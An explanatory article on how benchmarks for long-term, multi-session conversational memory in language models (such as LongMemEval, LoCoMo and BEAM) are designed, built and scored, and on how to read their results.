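# Benchmarks for long multi-session conversation with language models: how to build them and read their scores

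## What a multi-session conversation benchmark is

A multi-session conversation benchmark tests whether a language model, or an assistant built on one, can use what a person told it in earlier conversations. Its developers write or collect a long record of separate conversations with one user, give the record to the system, and then ask it questions that it can answer only from the record. The first public dataset of this kind appeared in 2021, when some leading chat models could read only about a hundred words of the preceding conversation. The longest records now reach ten million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and assistants such as ChatGPT keep notes on their users from one conversation to the next.

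Suppose that in March a user asks an assistant for help planning a vegetable garden and mentions in passing that her father has a knee operation on 12 August. In May she asks for help with an email telling her sister that the hospital has moved the operation to 26 August. In July she asks, "Which week in August should I take off to look after my father?" The right answer is the week of the 26th. An assistant that recommends the week of the 12th has remembered the original date but missed the change. One that offers general advice about caring for relatives has probably lost both dates. The July message doesn't mention the operation or its date, so the assistant needs information from the earlier conversations to answer correctly.

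*ConvoMem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) tests whether a model can recall what a user said earlier and whether it can use that information when the user doesn't repeat it. In one sample, a user moves a client meeting from Tuesday to Friday and later asks when it is. In another, a user with a broken ankle asks for relaxing weekend ideas weeks after the accident, without mentioning the ankle again. A good answer suggests only activities that don't require moving around.

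### The parts of a sample

Each message in the garden story, whether the user or the assistant wrote it, is a turn. A session is one continuous conversation, usually dated. The history is the ordered set of past sessions that the system receives before the test. The March and May sessions are evidence sessions, because each contains a fact that the answer needs. Between March and July, a real user would also have asked about unrelated topics, such as recipes and spreadsheets. Benchmark makers imitate this with filler sessions, which lengthen the history but contribute nothing to the answer. A sample is one test item, consisting of a history, a question or task, and the answer or scoring rubric.

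Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, a benchmark of 500 questions about conversations between a user and an assistant, write the sample as a 4-tuple:

(S, q, t_q, a), where S = [(t_1, S_1), (t_2, S_2), …, (t_N, S_N)] and t_q > t_N.

S is the history, a sequence of N sessions ordered from earliest to latest, and each session S_i has a timestamp t_i. The user asks the question q on date t_q, which is always later than the last session. The answer a is a short phrase when that is enough. For an open-ended question, such as the July question, a is a rubric in plain language, for instance "recommends the days from 26 August and does not recommend the week of the 12th".

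Some questions cannot be answered without the question date. "How many weeks are left until my father's operation?" has one answer on 1 July and another on 1 August. The tuple does not mark which parts of the history are evidence and which are filler. LongMemEval labels where each piece of evidence is and uses the labels to check what a system retrieved, but the system receives all the sessions without these labels.

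*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAM, a benchmark in which the history is a single running sequence of messages and the question is the next message. BEAM has twenty questions for each of its 100 conversations, whereas LongMemEval has a separate history for every question. Sharing a history saves a lot of computation because a system has to process it only once, but it also means that one odd conversation affects twenty results.

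Anyone comparing two papers needs to check how each defines "turn", because the same history can be 100 turns in one and 200 in the other. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) counts a user's message and the assistant's reply together as one turn, while Wu and colleagues call that pair a round.

### Two ways to take the test

A model's context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that it can read at once. If the conversation history fits, the evaluator can paste in all of it, add the question and let the model answer. This is the full-context baseline, which Wu and colleagues call offline reading. Alternatively, the evaluator can feed the sessions in order, one at a time, to a memory system, which is software that stores what seems to matter and later gives the model a selection of what it stored. Some memory systems keep the old messages and search them when a question arrives. Others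 keep a list of facts and add, edit and delete entries. A third kind encodes the history in the model's parameters.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reduces the session-by-session procedure to two operations. Insert takes the current memory and the next session and returns an updated memory. After the last session, Query takes the finished memory and the question and returns a limited amount of text, which a fixed model uses to write the answer. The histories in the benchmark record software agents working on websites, but the scheme fits conversation just as well.

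The system finishes building its memory before anyone asks the question. So in March it has to decide whether to keep a date that came up in a chat about vegetables, with no hint that anyone will ask about it. A model with the whole history in its context window doesn't have to make that decision, because it can go back to every sentence once it has the question.

Wu and colleagues measured how much this can lower accuracy. In August 2024 they took 97 of their questions, built short histories of three to six sessions, and had people type these session by session into two commercial assistants with memory, ChatGPT and Coze, before asking the question in a fresh session. GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly when it read the full history at once. ChatGPT running on GPT-4o got 57.7%, and Coze running on the same model got 33.0%. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on,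 and Coze often failed to record facts that the user had mentioned only indirectly. ChatGPT did better (71.1%) with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that reading ability was not what limited its score. The products have changed since 2024, so these results are a poor guide to them now, but they show that one model can do very well or poorly on the same questions depending on how it receives the history.

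Suppose a full-context model and a memory system both score 60%. The full-context model had every fact in its context, so all its errors are failures to find the relevant facts or to reason about them. Its score applies to histories of about that length, and a history that overflows the context window has no full-context score. The memory system's score is roughly the product of three rates: the share of questions for which it stored the evidence, the share of those for which it retrieved the evidence, and the share of those it answered correctly. Rates of 95%, 70% and 90% give about 60%, as do rates of 70%, 95% and 90%, but the first system mainly needs better retrieval and the second mainly needs better storage.

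The three rates differ in practice. *Recall or Recheck?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight memory systems on tasks that an assistant performs on a simulated phone. Most of the systems had stored over 90% of the earlier records that the tasks required, but the assistants retrieved only about half of those records, even with the strongest memory systems. A final score does not separate storage failures from retrieval failures.

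A system can also answer correctly from a faulty memory. If it has stored both operation dates without recording that the second replaced the first, it may well answer "the 26th" in July and "the 12th" a week later. In *MemOps*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to scoring only final answers. They add that a full-context model has a similar problem, since raw text doesn't mark statements that the user has since corrected. Their samples record each fact the user added, changed or withdrew, so that an evaluator can test those steps separately.

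A memory system often scores lower than a model that reads the full history. On their hardest questions, which need facts from several messages, Pakhomov and colleagues got 70–82% with full-context reading. Mem0, a widely used memory system, got 30–45% on histories of under 150 conversations. They explain the gap by the fact that a conversation history starts at zero and grows slowly, so reading everything is feasible for a long while, until cost and delay rule it out. *Memanto* (2026), which presents a memory system, acknowledges a related point: as context windows grow, scores on the existing benchmarks depend more on the model's reasoning and less on the design of the memory. A high score on a history that fits comfortably in the context window is therefore weak evidence about any memory system.

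### Growth in length

The first dataset of this kind is Multi-Session Chat, which Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) built for *Beyond Goldfish Memory* because existing datasets stopped after a single session of 2 to 15 turns. Pairs of crowdworkers chatted in character, and workers later resumed each conversation as if one to seven hours or one to seven days had passed. The workers who resumed a conversation were not always the ones who had started it, so they relied on written summaries of what their characters had said. Conversations had at most five sessions. Xu and colleagues counted an average of 1,614 tokens per conversation, more than ten times what some leading chat models of the time could accept as input, though later papers put the average nearer 1,000.

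Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced LoCoMo in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024), objecting that earlier work had not tested beyond five sessions. LoCoMo's conversations have up to 32 sessions between two characters played by language models, with human editing. In the same year, Wu and colleagues introduced LongMemEval. They objected that LoCoMo and its predecessors mostly recorded people talking to people, had a fixed length of a few thousand tokens, and never asked about facts the user had since changed or things the assistant had said. LongMemEval comes in two standard lengths, about 115,000 and 1.5 million tokens, and its pipeline can compile longer histories. Tavakoli and colleagues later criticized existing benchmarks, including LongMemEval, for joining unrelated short sessions, because the abrupt changes of topic make the sessions easy to tell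 apart. Their benchmark, BEAM, generates each conversation from one continuous storyline, at lengths from 100,000 to ten million tokens.

| Benchmark | Preprint | Speakers | Sessions per history | Tokens, as its makers report | Mean tokens, as Wang and colleagues count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Session Chat | 2021 | two crowdworkers | up to 5 | 1,614 | not counted |
| LoCoMo | 2024 | two simulated people | up to 32 | 16,000 | 21,000 |
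| LongMemEval, shorter setting | 2024 | user and assistant | about 50 | 115,000 | 103,000 |
| LongMemEval, longer setting | 2024 | user and assistant | 500 | 1.5 million | not counted |
| BEAM | 2025 | user and assistant | about 5 to 100 | 100,000 to 10 million | 116,000 to 9.7 million |

The last two columns disagree because models split text into tokens in different ways and because papers differ on what to include. The figures for LoCoMo differ most. The abstract of the published version gives 16,000 tokens, and Tavakoli and colleagues give about 9,000. Wang and colleagues found 21,000, but they used a ten-conversation release and included the descriptions of images that the characters send each other. Turn counts for LoCoMo also differ. Maharana and colleagues report about 600 per conversation, while *MemUse* (2026) lists 294 because it counts one speaker at a time. Anyone who compares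 lengths across papers should recount them with one tokenizer, as Wang and colleagues did.

Tavakoli and colleagues report that context windows grew over the same years from between 512 and 2,048 tokens in early models to between 128,000 and a million in recent ones, with one model at ten million. LongMemEval's shorter setting, which just fits in a window of 128,000 tokens, once filled a good model's window but now takes up a small part of it. BEAM's longest conversations are still too long for most windows. None of the four models that Tavakoli and colleagues tested could hold ten million tokens, so for the full-context run they gave each model the most recent part of the conversation that fit. A score from such a run depends heavily on how much of the evidence is near the end of the conversation.

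The number of sessions in a history is a poor guide to its length in tokens, because session length varies widely between benchmarks. A session in LongMemEval's longer setting averages about 3,000 tokens. BEAM's largest histories have about 100 sessions, by the count in LongMemEval-V2, so each session is around 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes histories of only 25 sessions that average about 664,000 tokens, because the assistant uses software tools and the histories include everything the tools return.

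The length of a realistic history depends on what the assistant records. *MemUse* reports a four-month deployment in which 40 people held 1,872 sessions, or about 47 each, almost the same number as in LongMemEval's shorter setting. For an assistant that listens to its user all day, *MemArena* (2026) estimates that one person's spoken history approaches a million tokens after a few months. BEAM was the longest of the conversational benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compared in November 2026. LongMemEval-V2 reaches 115 million tokens, but it uses website records instead of chat.

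### Neighbouring kinds of test

Many tests of chat models use conversations of several turns within a single session. The application normally keeps the earlier messages in the context window, and the difficulty is staying consistent with them. Between sessions, information carries over only if software transfers it, and facts go out of date as time passes.

Results from Multi-Session Chat show how easily the two skills are confused. Xu and colleagues scored models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next message (lower is better). Giving their model the earlier sessions lowered its perplexity only from 9.30 to 9.08 over the whole fifth session, but from 10.46 to 7.94 on that session's opening message. People refer to the past when they meet again and then mostly talk about current topics, so an average over all replies is a poor measure of memory. Later benchmarks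 measure it more exactly with direct questions about the history.

The other related test is the "needle in a haystack" test, which Kamradt introduced in 2023. The tester plants one short statement in a long document and asks the model to find it. LongMemEval openly borrows this design, with evidence sessions as the needles and filler as the hay. The search is harder in LongMemEval because the evidence can be spread over as many as six sessions, and the user often reveals it while asking for something else. For example, a request for help with car insurance reveals that the user has just bought a car. Corrections add another difficulty, because a search for the father's operation finds two matching sentences, and only their order in time shows which one is current.

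The boundary is not sharp, though, because a system can pick out the evidence without following the user's life if filler and evidence differ visibly in topic or style. The benchmark is then closer to a search for a planted sentence. Tavakoli and colleagues make essentially this criticism of stitched-together sessions.

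## Deciding which abilities to test

"Good memory" is too vague to test, so a designer has to break it down into types of question. The July question about the father's operation needs several abilities at once, so a wrong answer may not show which one failed. To find out, the designer can also test the abilities one at a time, with questions such as "What date did I first give you for the operation?" and "When is the operation now?"

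A benchmark designer can begin by listing what people will want from the assistant. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026) does this for assistants whose memory feeds into further work. It lists six kinds of request: the gist of a past discussion, a single fact, a count or complete list, the current state of something that changes, a link between records, and an absence ("Which decisions have not been revisited?"). Searching for old messages that resemble the question works well for the gist. It is much less reliable for a count, which one missed message can make wrong, or for an absence, which often no message states. Sorting test questions by topic would hide such differences, because two questions on the same topic can require very different things from a memory system.

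### The categories of four benchmarks

The four benchmarks use different names for their categories, so the table groups the categories by what the system has to do. A dash means the benchmark has no separate category for that ability, though some of its questions may still need it.

| Ability | Example | Evidence it requires | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM | ConvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
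| Recall what the user said | "What university is Emma attending?" | one user message | single-hop | single-session-user | information extraction | user facts |
| Recall what the assistant said | "What project management tool did you recommend for my team?" | one assistant message | – | single-session-assistant | – | assistant facts |
| Combine facts | "How many different banks did I consider for my mortgage?" | every message that names a bank | multi-hop | multi-session | multi-hop reasoning | – |
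| Reason about time | days between two property viewings | both dates, from the text or the session dates | temporal | temporal-reasoning | temporal reasoning | – |
| Put events in order | how the user's plans developed, step by step | messages from across the history, with their order | – | – | event ordering | – |
| Use the latest version of a fact | "When is the client meeting?" | the old statement and its replacement | – | knowledge-update | information update | changing facts |
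| Notice a contradiction | "Have I ever attended any real estate webinars or investor meetups?" | two statements that cannot both be true | – | – | contradiction resolution | – |
| Follow a preference | "What framework would you recommend for building a dashboard?" | a remark about what the user likes | – | single-session-preference | preference following | preferences |
| Follow a standing instruction | "How should I allocate my funds for the upcoming quarter?" | an earlier request for detailed cost breakdowns | – | – | instruction following | – |
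| Apply an unmentioned circumstance | "What should I do this weekend to relax?" | the message about the broken ankle | – | – | – | implicit connections |
| Abstain | "What's John's phone number?" | messages about John that never give the number | adversarial | abstention | abstention | abstention |
| Summarize | the story of a property purchase so far | messages from the whole history | separate task | – | summarization | – |
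| Add general knowledge | "Would Caroline likely have Dr. Seuss books on her bookshelf?" | a related remark and knowledge of the world | commonsense or world knowledge | – | – | – |

LongMemEval tests five abilities with seven question types. Wu and colleagues use separate types for facts from the user and facts from the assistant, and they add a type for preferences, which are not on their list of abilities. ConvoMem has no category for combining facts because Pakhomov and colleagues treat the number of messages containing the evidence as a separate setting. By their counts, about half the questions need two or more messages. For example, a user buys 50 shares, buys 30 more, sells 20 and later asks how many are left. This separation lets an evaluator see whether a system has trouble with a kind of fact or with the number of messages.

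Two benchmarks can use the same label for different tasks. Wu and colleagues made their abstention questions by giving ordinary questions a false premise, whereas ConvoMem's ask for a detail that never came up. The label "temporal" covers an even wider range of tasks. *SGMem* quotes a LoCoMo example, "Which country was Jolene located in during the last week of August 2023?", which requires finding an event by its date. LongMemEval has "Which seeds were started first, the tomatoes or the marigolds?", which requires a comparison. Papers also disagree about what a benchmark covers. Pakhomov and colleagues credit LoCoMo with questions about changing facts, while Wu and colleagues and Tavakoli and colleagues say it has none. Reading twenty of a benchmark's questions is a better way to check what it tests than reading a comparison table.

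Knowledge updates and contradictions are easy to confuse because both involve two statements that disagree. In BEAM, the correct response to an update gives the newer value, while the correct response to a contradiction points out the conflict and asks which statement is right. The designer therefore needs a rule for when a later statement counts as a correction. The wording of the question can also change the answer. In two of BEAM's published examples, apparently about the same property investor, the answer to how much the user "had set aside" as initial capital is $50,000, but the answer to "How much initial capital have I allocated for real estate investing?" is $60,000, the current figure.

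The designer also has to decide how many questions to give each ability. *ContextFact* (2026) counts 1,540 questions in LoCoMo's ten-conversation release, excluding the adversarial ones. Of these, 841 are single-hop, so a system that answered only those correctly would score 55%. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) also excludes the adversarial questions, citing earlier practice. A LoCoMo score computed this way does not measure abstention.

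Abstention is easy to overlook in LongMemEval. *ContextFact* divides all 500 questions among six types, with no separate entry for abstention, while *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline* lists 470 under the same six. The missing 30 match the number of abstention questions, 12 of which are in the multi-session group. BEAM avoids both problems by choosing two questions per ability for each conversation, but its average therefore gives summaries the same weight as simple recall. Separate scores for each ability let readers apply their own weights.

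### Operations, psychology and group chats

Three benchmarks from 2026 divide up memory differently. MemOps starts from how the user's messages should affect the memory. Hao and colleagues distinguish four basic operations: remember a new fact, forget one on request, update one, and reflect, which means drawing a limited conclusion from several clues. A fifth type combines these operations over time. For each operation, the sample records its type, its target, the old and new values, and the user's exact words as evidence. In the garden story, the May message would count as an update, changing the date of the father's surgery from 12 August to 26 August. The evaluator can then ask which message caused a change, what the change applied to, and what was true afterwards.

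The table above has no category for forgetting, but MemOps shows why it should. In one kind of sample, the user gives the assistant a temporary credential and another fact that it should keep, then later asks it to delete only the credential. A system can fail by revealing the credential or by losing the other fact. A test that checked only for leaks would give full marks to a system that erased everything. The scheme works best for facts with a definite value, such as an address or a password. A user's slowly changing opinion of a colleague is harder to record as an old value and a new one.

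Shen, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *EvolMem*, take their categories from cognitive psychology. Declarative memory covers facts and events that a person can consciously recall, and they divide it into five abilities:

- retrieval, finding key information among irrelevant material;
- summarization, revising what is stored as goals or conditions change;
- isolation, keeping track of which source a piece of information came from;
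- inference, drawing conclusions from conflicting clues;
- reproduction, reconstructing a procedure shown earlier.

Non-declarative memory shapes behaviour without conscious recall. The tests for it here cover learning, which is picking up a rule from repeated experience and applying it to new cases, and habituation, which is continuing to follow the user's earlier instructions.

The analogy with human memory is loose. In psychology, habituation usually means responding less to a repeated stimulus, and EvolMem's version is much closer to BEAM's instruction following. A language model that reads old sessions gets its facts and rules from the same text, so the two kinds of memory needn't involve different mechanisms. The division is still a useful checklist, because question lists built around facts tend to leave out learned rules and the sources of information. The seven models that Shen and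 colleagues tested averaged 67% on the declarative tasks and 37% on the others, though scoring methods vary by task.

EverMemBench changes who is talking. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, simulate five workplace projects, each with several group chats that run for a year and contain about a million tokens. In a conversation with one user, "I'll do it" has an obvious owner. In a group, the system has to know who wrote it and whether someone else took over the job later. The 2,400 questions cover nine tasks in three groups:

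- Fine-grained recall tests single facts, chains of facts and lengths of time.
- Memory awareness tests whether the system applies unwritten norms, notices when a request breaks a rule, and follows the newest version of a policy.
- Profile understanding tests whether it can match a person's writing style, skills and professional role.

One memory-awareness question is about who should own a change to a shared database schema. The right answer is the developer who defined the schema in a little over ten messages. Another developer only uses the schema but has written more than thirty messages about it, so a system that picks whoever mentions it most will get the answer wrong. This kind of test is necessary for an assistant in a team's chat channel, but not for a personal assistant with one user.

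### Three levels of demand

Questions also differ in how much help they give the system. A direct question such as "When is the client meeting?" is the least demanding kind, because it makes clear that there is something to look up and shares words with the message that contains the answer.

At the next level, the system has to apply a fact that the user doesn't ask about, such as the broken ankle when the user wants weekend ideas. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) consists of cases like this, in which an earlier remark limits what counts as a good reply but doesn't resemble the later request. *Towards Root Memory* (2026) separates memories that are similar to the question from memories that the answer logically depends on. When asked for weekend ideas, a system that searches by similarity could retrieve an old chat about favourite weekend hikes instead of the broken ankle, and recommend a hike.

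A benchmark made up entirely of such cases would reward an assistant that brought up the ankle in every reply, so it also needs requests for which the ankle is irrelevant, such as converting pounds to kilograms. *RealCompanion* (2026) uses real messages between ten people and a companion app, over 36 to 120 days, and labels whether each test message needs memory. It separately scores whether the assistant holds back when memory is unnecessary, retrieves the right message, and uses it in the reply.

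The highest level is acting across dependent tasks. Suppose the assistant books the daughter's train for 25 August and arranges for a neighbour to water the garden while she is away. If the hospital moves the operation again, the assistant has to remember both arrangements and change them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with persistent memory, describes a benchmark of this kind called MemoryArena (not the MemArena mentioned earlier). Its tasks span several sessions, and earlier actions and feedback should change what the system retrieves later. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that good results on conversational questions do not necessarily carry over to such tasks. A designer who cares about actions therefore has to test them directly. The drawback is that mistakes accumulate. If the assistant books the wrong train, the next step in the answer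 key is no longer correct.

### Memory or reasoning?

The higher levels need more inference, so they may no longer measure memory. Petrov and colleagues object that LoCoMo and LongMemEval often present reasoning tasks as memory tasks. In one LoCoMo conversation, John says that his children have so much while others don't. The question is what his financial status might be, and the expected answer is "Middle-class or wealthy". In another, Caroline says she has lots of children's books, including classics, and the system has to judge whether she would own any by Dr. Seuss. Neither conversation states the answer. A memory system could store both remarks word for word and still fail if the model that reads them draws a different conclusion. Petrov and colleagues argue that such questions favour systems that reason well rather than those that store facts reliably.

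The two examples are weaker evidence than they look. Both carry LoCoMo's label "category 3", which *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline* identifies as open-domain. Maharana and colleagues call this type "commonsense or world knowledge", so they included the reasoning on purpose. The category accounts for 96 of the 1,540 questions that *ContextFact* counts, about 6%, and an evaluator can easily report its score separately.

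LongMemEval's error analysis better supports the broader complaint. Wu and colleagues examined the errors of three models that used the paper's best memory design. In 15–19% of all cases, the system retrieved the right evidence but the model still answered wrongly. These cases made up 40–50% of the errors, so differences between systems' scores on this benchmark may depend in large part on how well their models read.

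Petrov and colleagues propose questions that need little or no reasoning, but their own test includes questions that require inference of a kind that suits a database. The test uses records of employees, students, patients and bank clients. To answer "which company does Alice Smith work at now?", a system has to follow two changes of employer and a change of company name. Other questions involve counting or working out who lost a job when a company closed. Petrov and colleagues work for xmemory, whose product stores memories as structured records and came first in the test. They acknowledge that the test doesn't measure every form of open-ended conversational memory.

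The best reply to the objection is that an assistant needs both to remember facts and to draw inferences from them. Remembering a user's broken ankle is no use if the assistant then suggests hiking trails. The user never said not to suggest hiking, so the assistant has to infer it. A benchmark that didn't test inference would contain only direct questions. The designer can keep the harder questions and measure the two abilities separately.

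The main way to separate memory failures from other failures is the evidence-only condition, in which the model sees just the sessions that contain the answer. If it fails there, the cause is its reasoning or a faulty question. If it succeeds there but fails with the full history, it had trouble storing, finding or picking out the evidence. *Towards Root Memory* makes a similar split by supplying ready-made memory entries in one version of its test and the raw conversations in the other. Pakhomov and colleagues go further and keep only questions that models answer reliably when given the evidence, on the principle that "we test memory systems, not reading comprehension". This makes later failures easier to interpret, but it also removes questions that require inferences the checking models find hard.

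*REMem* (2026) tests recollection on conversations and reasoning on reading-comprehension questions. Using separate datasets is simple, but it can't show whether a system reasons well about the conversations it has stored. To test that, an evaluator can give two copies of the system the same history, then ask one "When is my father's operation?" and the other "Which week in August should I take off to look after my father?" If the system gets the date right but the week wrong, it has the fact but did not apply it. A third run, with the second question and no history, shows how often the model picks the right week by luck.

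## Writing the facts, the conversations and the answer key

After choosing which abilities to test, the designer needs facts about an imaginary user, conversations that reveal those facts, and an answer key that agrees with both. The order in which these are written matters because each piece has to fit the earlier ones, and any mismatch introduces errors. LoCoMo starts with the conversations and ends with the questions. LongMemEval starts with the questions and their evidence, and BEAM starts with a story plan. *Ground Truth First*, by the independent researcher Spencer (2026), starts with a dated list of facts, from which a program derives the questions.

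### Conversation first: LoCoMo

Maharana and colleagues used a language model to expand short character descriptions from Multi-Session Chat into full personas. For each character, a model then wrote a graph of up to 25 life events over several months. Each event has a date, and links run from causes to effects, so an injury in one month can lead to a new hobby in the next. Two models played two of these characters through a series of dated sessions. For each session, a model received its persona, a summary of the conversation so far and the latest events in its character's life. It could also look up notes on earlier turns, share photos and react to the other character's photos.

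Models that play a role for this long lose track of details. Human annotators therefore read the conversations, removed inconsistencies and compared the text with the event graphs, editing nearly 15% of the turns. After this editing, annotators wrote the questions and marked the turns that contain each answer.

When the questions are written after the conversations, nobody has to change a conversation to fit a question. Facts come up when a character has a reason to mention them, and the question writer can use remarks that nobody planned. But the writer can ask only about what the conversations happen to contain. If no character corrects an earlier statement, the writer can't write a knowledge-update question. Counting questions are risky too, because the writer has to find every mention of, say, a hiking trip, and missing one makes the answer key wrong. The event graph is only a partial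 safeguard, since the models can leave out events or add new ones. In *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), penfieldlabs counted 99 score-corrupting errors in 1,540 questions.

Published figures for LoCoMo differ because the team cut the dataset down after its first release. The preprint of February 2024 describes 50 conversations that average about 300 turns and 9,000 tokens. The set that researchers can download has 10 conversations, averaging about 16,600 tokens, with 1,986 questions. The first release contained the 50 conversations without any questions, and a user asked for the missing parts on the project's GitHub page (praeclarumjj3, 2024, *Evaluation Benchmark Details*). Maharana later replied in the thread that the team had released annotated data for the conference version of the paper, and had cut the earlier release down "to retain the longest conversations", which raised the average length.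 Of the 1,986 questions, 446 are adversarial, and many papers use only the other 1,540.

Later papers often mix the two sets. In June 2026, *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* still described LoCoMo as 50 conversations of about 300 turns, each with roughly 200 questions. The first two figures match the preprint and the third matches the release. Multiplying 50 by 200 gives 10,000 questions, five times the actual number. Pakhomov and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe LoCoMo as 10 conversations of 9,000 tokens and list 7,512 questions in a table. A paper that reports a LoCoMo score should name the data file and count its contents. Because the release has only ten conversations, one badly edited conversation can distort a tenth of the result.

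### Evidence first: LongMemEval

Wu and colleagues started with a list of 164 user attributes, which are topics on which people tell an assistant about themselves, such as commuting, pets or job promotions. The attributes fall into five groups: demographic information, lifestyle, situational context, life events and belongings. For each attribute, Llama 3 70B wrote a long paragraph of recent personal facts about an imaginary user. A model then proposed questions and answers based on these paragraphs.

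The models produced about 1,000 candidates for each question type, but most were poor, and Wu and colleagues kept about 5%, usually after rewriting them. (These numbers are rough, since 5% of 1,000 is 50, and the six types in the finished benchmark average 78 questions each, excluding abstention questions.) Human experts then split each answer into evidence statements, the separate facts that a system would have to know.

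The father's knee operation is an invented example that follows the whole procedure of Wu and colleagues.

The attribute is "illness or surgeries", from the group of life events. The model writes a paragraph about a user whose father has a bad knee and an operation on 12 August, and whose sister lives far away and wants to know how he is. It then proposes some questions. "What operation is my father having?" asks for a fact that never changes, so it can't test a knowledge update. "How do I feel about my father's operation?" has no definite answer. An expert keeps the topic, adds a change of date and writes "What date is my father's knee operation?" The answer is 26 August, and there are two evidence statements:

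- 14 March: My father's knee operation is on 12 August.
- 20 May: The hospital has moved my father's knee operation to 26 August.

The expert dates the question 8 July. If it were dated before 20 May, the correct answer would be 12 August, and if it were dated after 26 August, it would make no sense in the present tense.

A system can answer from the second statement alone. The first is included to make an outdated answer possible. An expert who wants a question that needs both statements can ask, "By how many days did the hospital postpone the operation?" (14).

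Two models then generate one evidence session for each statement. One plays the user. It receives the background paragraph and one evidence statement, and is instructed to ask the assistant for help with a task, reveal the fact along the way and write only one or two plain sentences at a time. It must also avoid mentioning the other statement. The second model plays the assistant without special instructions, and the conversation lasts at most ten rounds. In the March session, the user asks which vegetables need little attention in mid-August, because her father's operation is on the 12th. In the May session, she asks for help with an email to her sister about the new date.

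Annotators then read every session, and Wu and colleagues report that about 70% needed editing. The annotators checked that the session contained its own fact and none of the others, that the wording was casual, and that the conversation ended properly. Dates needed extra attention because models tend to write them too formally. An editor might change "My father's knee surgery has been rescheduled to August 26th, 2023" to "they've pushed dad's knee op back to 26 August". Shortening the date to "the 26th" would spoil the sample, because in a message from 20 May it would mean 26 May. The editor also has to check that the old date doesn't appear in the May session, since the background paragraph given to the model playing the user includes it.

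LongMemEval's annotators tried to vary where evidence statements appear in a session, but most ended up near the beginning. A memory system that used only the first few messages of each session would probably do better on LongMemEval than with real users.

The last step is to add filler. For a history of 50 sessions, the example needs 48 filler sessions, and Wu and colleagues' fixed mixture gives 12 from ShareGPT, 12 from UltraChat and 24 simulated sessions about other attributes. ShareGPT is a collection of chats that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share, while UltraChat consists of chats between models. The simulated sessions must not interfere with the answer. "Loss of loved ones" is also on the list of attributes, and a session in which the user mourns her father would ruin this sample. A program shuffles all the sessions, swaps the two evidence sessions if they are in the wrong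 order, and gives the filler dates that fit around 14 March and 20 May. The finished sample might look like this:

| Date | Content | Origin | Label hidden from the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February to 13 March | 15 sessions, such as one about a spreadsheet formula | mixed | filler |
| 14 March | vegetables that need little attention in mid-August | simulated, then edited | evidence: 12 August |
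| 15 March to 19 May | 20 sessions, such as one about choosing a tent | mixed | filler |
| 20 May | an email to the user's sister | simulated, then edited | evidence: 26 August |
| 21 May to 7 July | 13 sessions, such as one about a bread recipe | mixed | filler |
| 8 July | "What date is my father's knee operation?" | written by an expert | answer: 26 August |

The main advantage of this order is that the answer is known before the conversation is written. An editor checking a session looks for one known sentence, which is much easier than searching a finished conversation for everything relevant to a question. The designer can also write as many questions of each type as the benchmark needs, and can lengthen the history without changing the evidence. But the method takes a lot of skilled work to produce only 500 questions. The imaginary user's life is also inconsistent. A user who grows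 vegetables one day may have no garden the next, because each simulated session starts from a paragraph about one attribute and the borrowed chats come from strangers.

### Plan first: BEAM

Tavakoli and colleagues wanted every part of a history to belong to the same story, so they planned the story before generating any messages. They chose the subject areas themselves. The finished benchmark has 19, including coding, trip planning and emotional support. GPT-4.1 generated titles and themes, and people removed those that were too similar.

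Each of the 100 conversations then received a user profile, a set of relatives and friends of plausible ages, and a timeline. To vary the users' personalities, a program drew six of the sixteen Myers–Briggs types at random, from 8,008 possible combinations, and a model blended them into one description. Another model wrote 15 to 20 narratives, threads such as a career or a goal that develop over the conversation.

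A model wrote the plan from this material. The plan consists of dated stages, each with a fixed number of bullet points, and each bullet point describes the next step in one of the threads. The first versions of the plans didn't provide enough material for questions about updates, contradictions and standing instructions, so GPT-4.1 went through each plan again and added three bullet points to every stage for these abilities. In a BEAM version of the garden story, the March stage would give 12 August as the date of the father's operation, and one of the bullet points added to the May stage would change it to the 26th.

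A model turned the bullet points into user messages in small batches, because it tended to repeat itself when it was given a whole stage at once. One model then answered as the assistant while another played the user. Tavakoli and colleagues added two detectors so that the conversation wouldn't read like an interview, with questions and answers strictly alternating. The first checks whether the assistant has asked the user something, such as what the weather is like where she lives, and if so, the user model replies. The second judges whether a real user would want to follow up, perhaps because the answer was incomplete or hard to understand. Each detector can extend an exchange at most twice, which keeps the models from thanking and questioning each other indefinitely.

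One plan can't fill ten million tokens, so the longest conversations use ten linked plans. In some, the plans cover successive periods of the user's life, such as a trip abroad and then a job search. In others, the ten plans divide up one large event: three might cover the preparations for a trip, five the trip itself and two the time afterwards. The user's parents, partner and children stay the same while new acquaintances appear. The model receives summaries of the earlier plans and outlines of the later ones when it writes each plan, so a user can book a flight in one plan for the date she travels in another.

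Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, used the plan to write the questions. For a question about a knowledge update, it looked for a bullet point with a fact and a later one that revised it. Every bullet point has an index number that links it to the messages written from it, so the model could read those messages and cite them as sources for the answer. A human evaluator discarded unsupported questions and corrected small errors, and Tavakoli and colleagues chose 20 of the remaining questions for each conversation.

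With the index numbers, nobody has to read a million tokens to find the evidence. But the numbers cover only what the plan contains, and the models that write the messages can add other details. This matters most for abstention questions, which Tavakoli and colleagues generated from the plan alone. If the plan never names the hospital, "Which hospital is operating on my father?" appears to have no answer. But the model playing the user may have named one in passing, and the evaluator would have to search the entire conversation to rule that out. Accidental contradictions are a similar problem, because the answer key covers only the deliberate ones.

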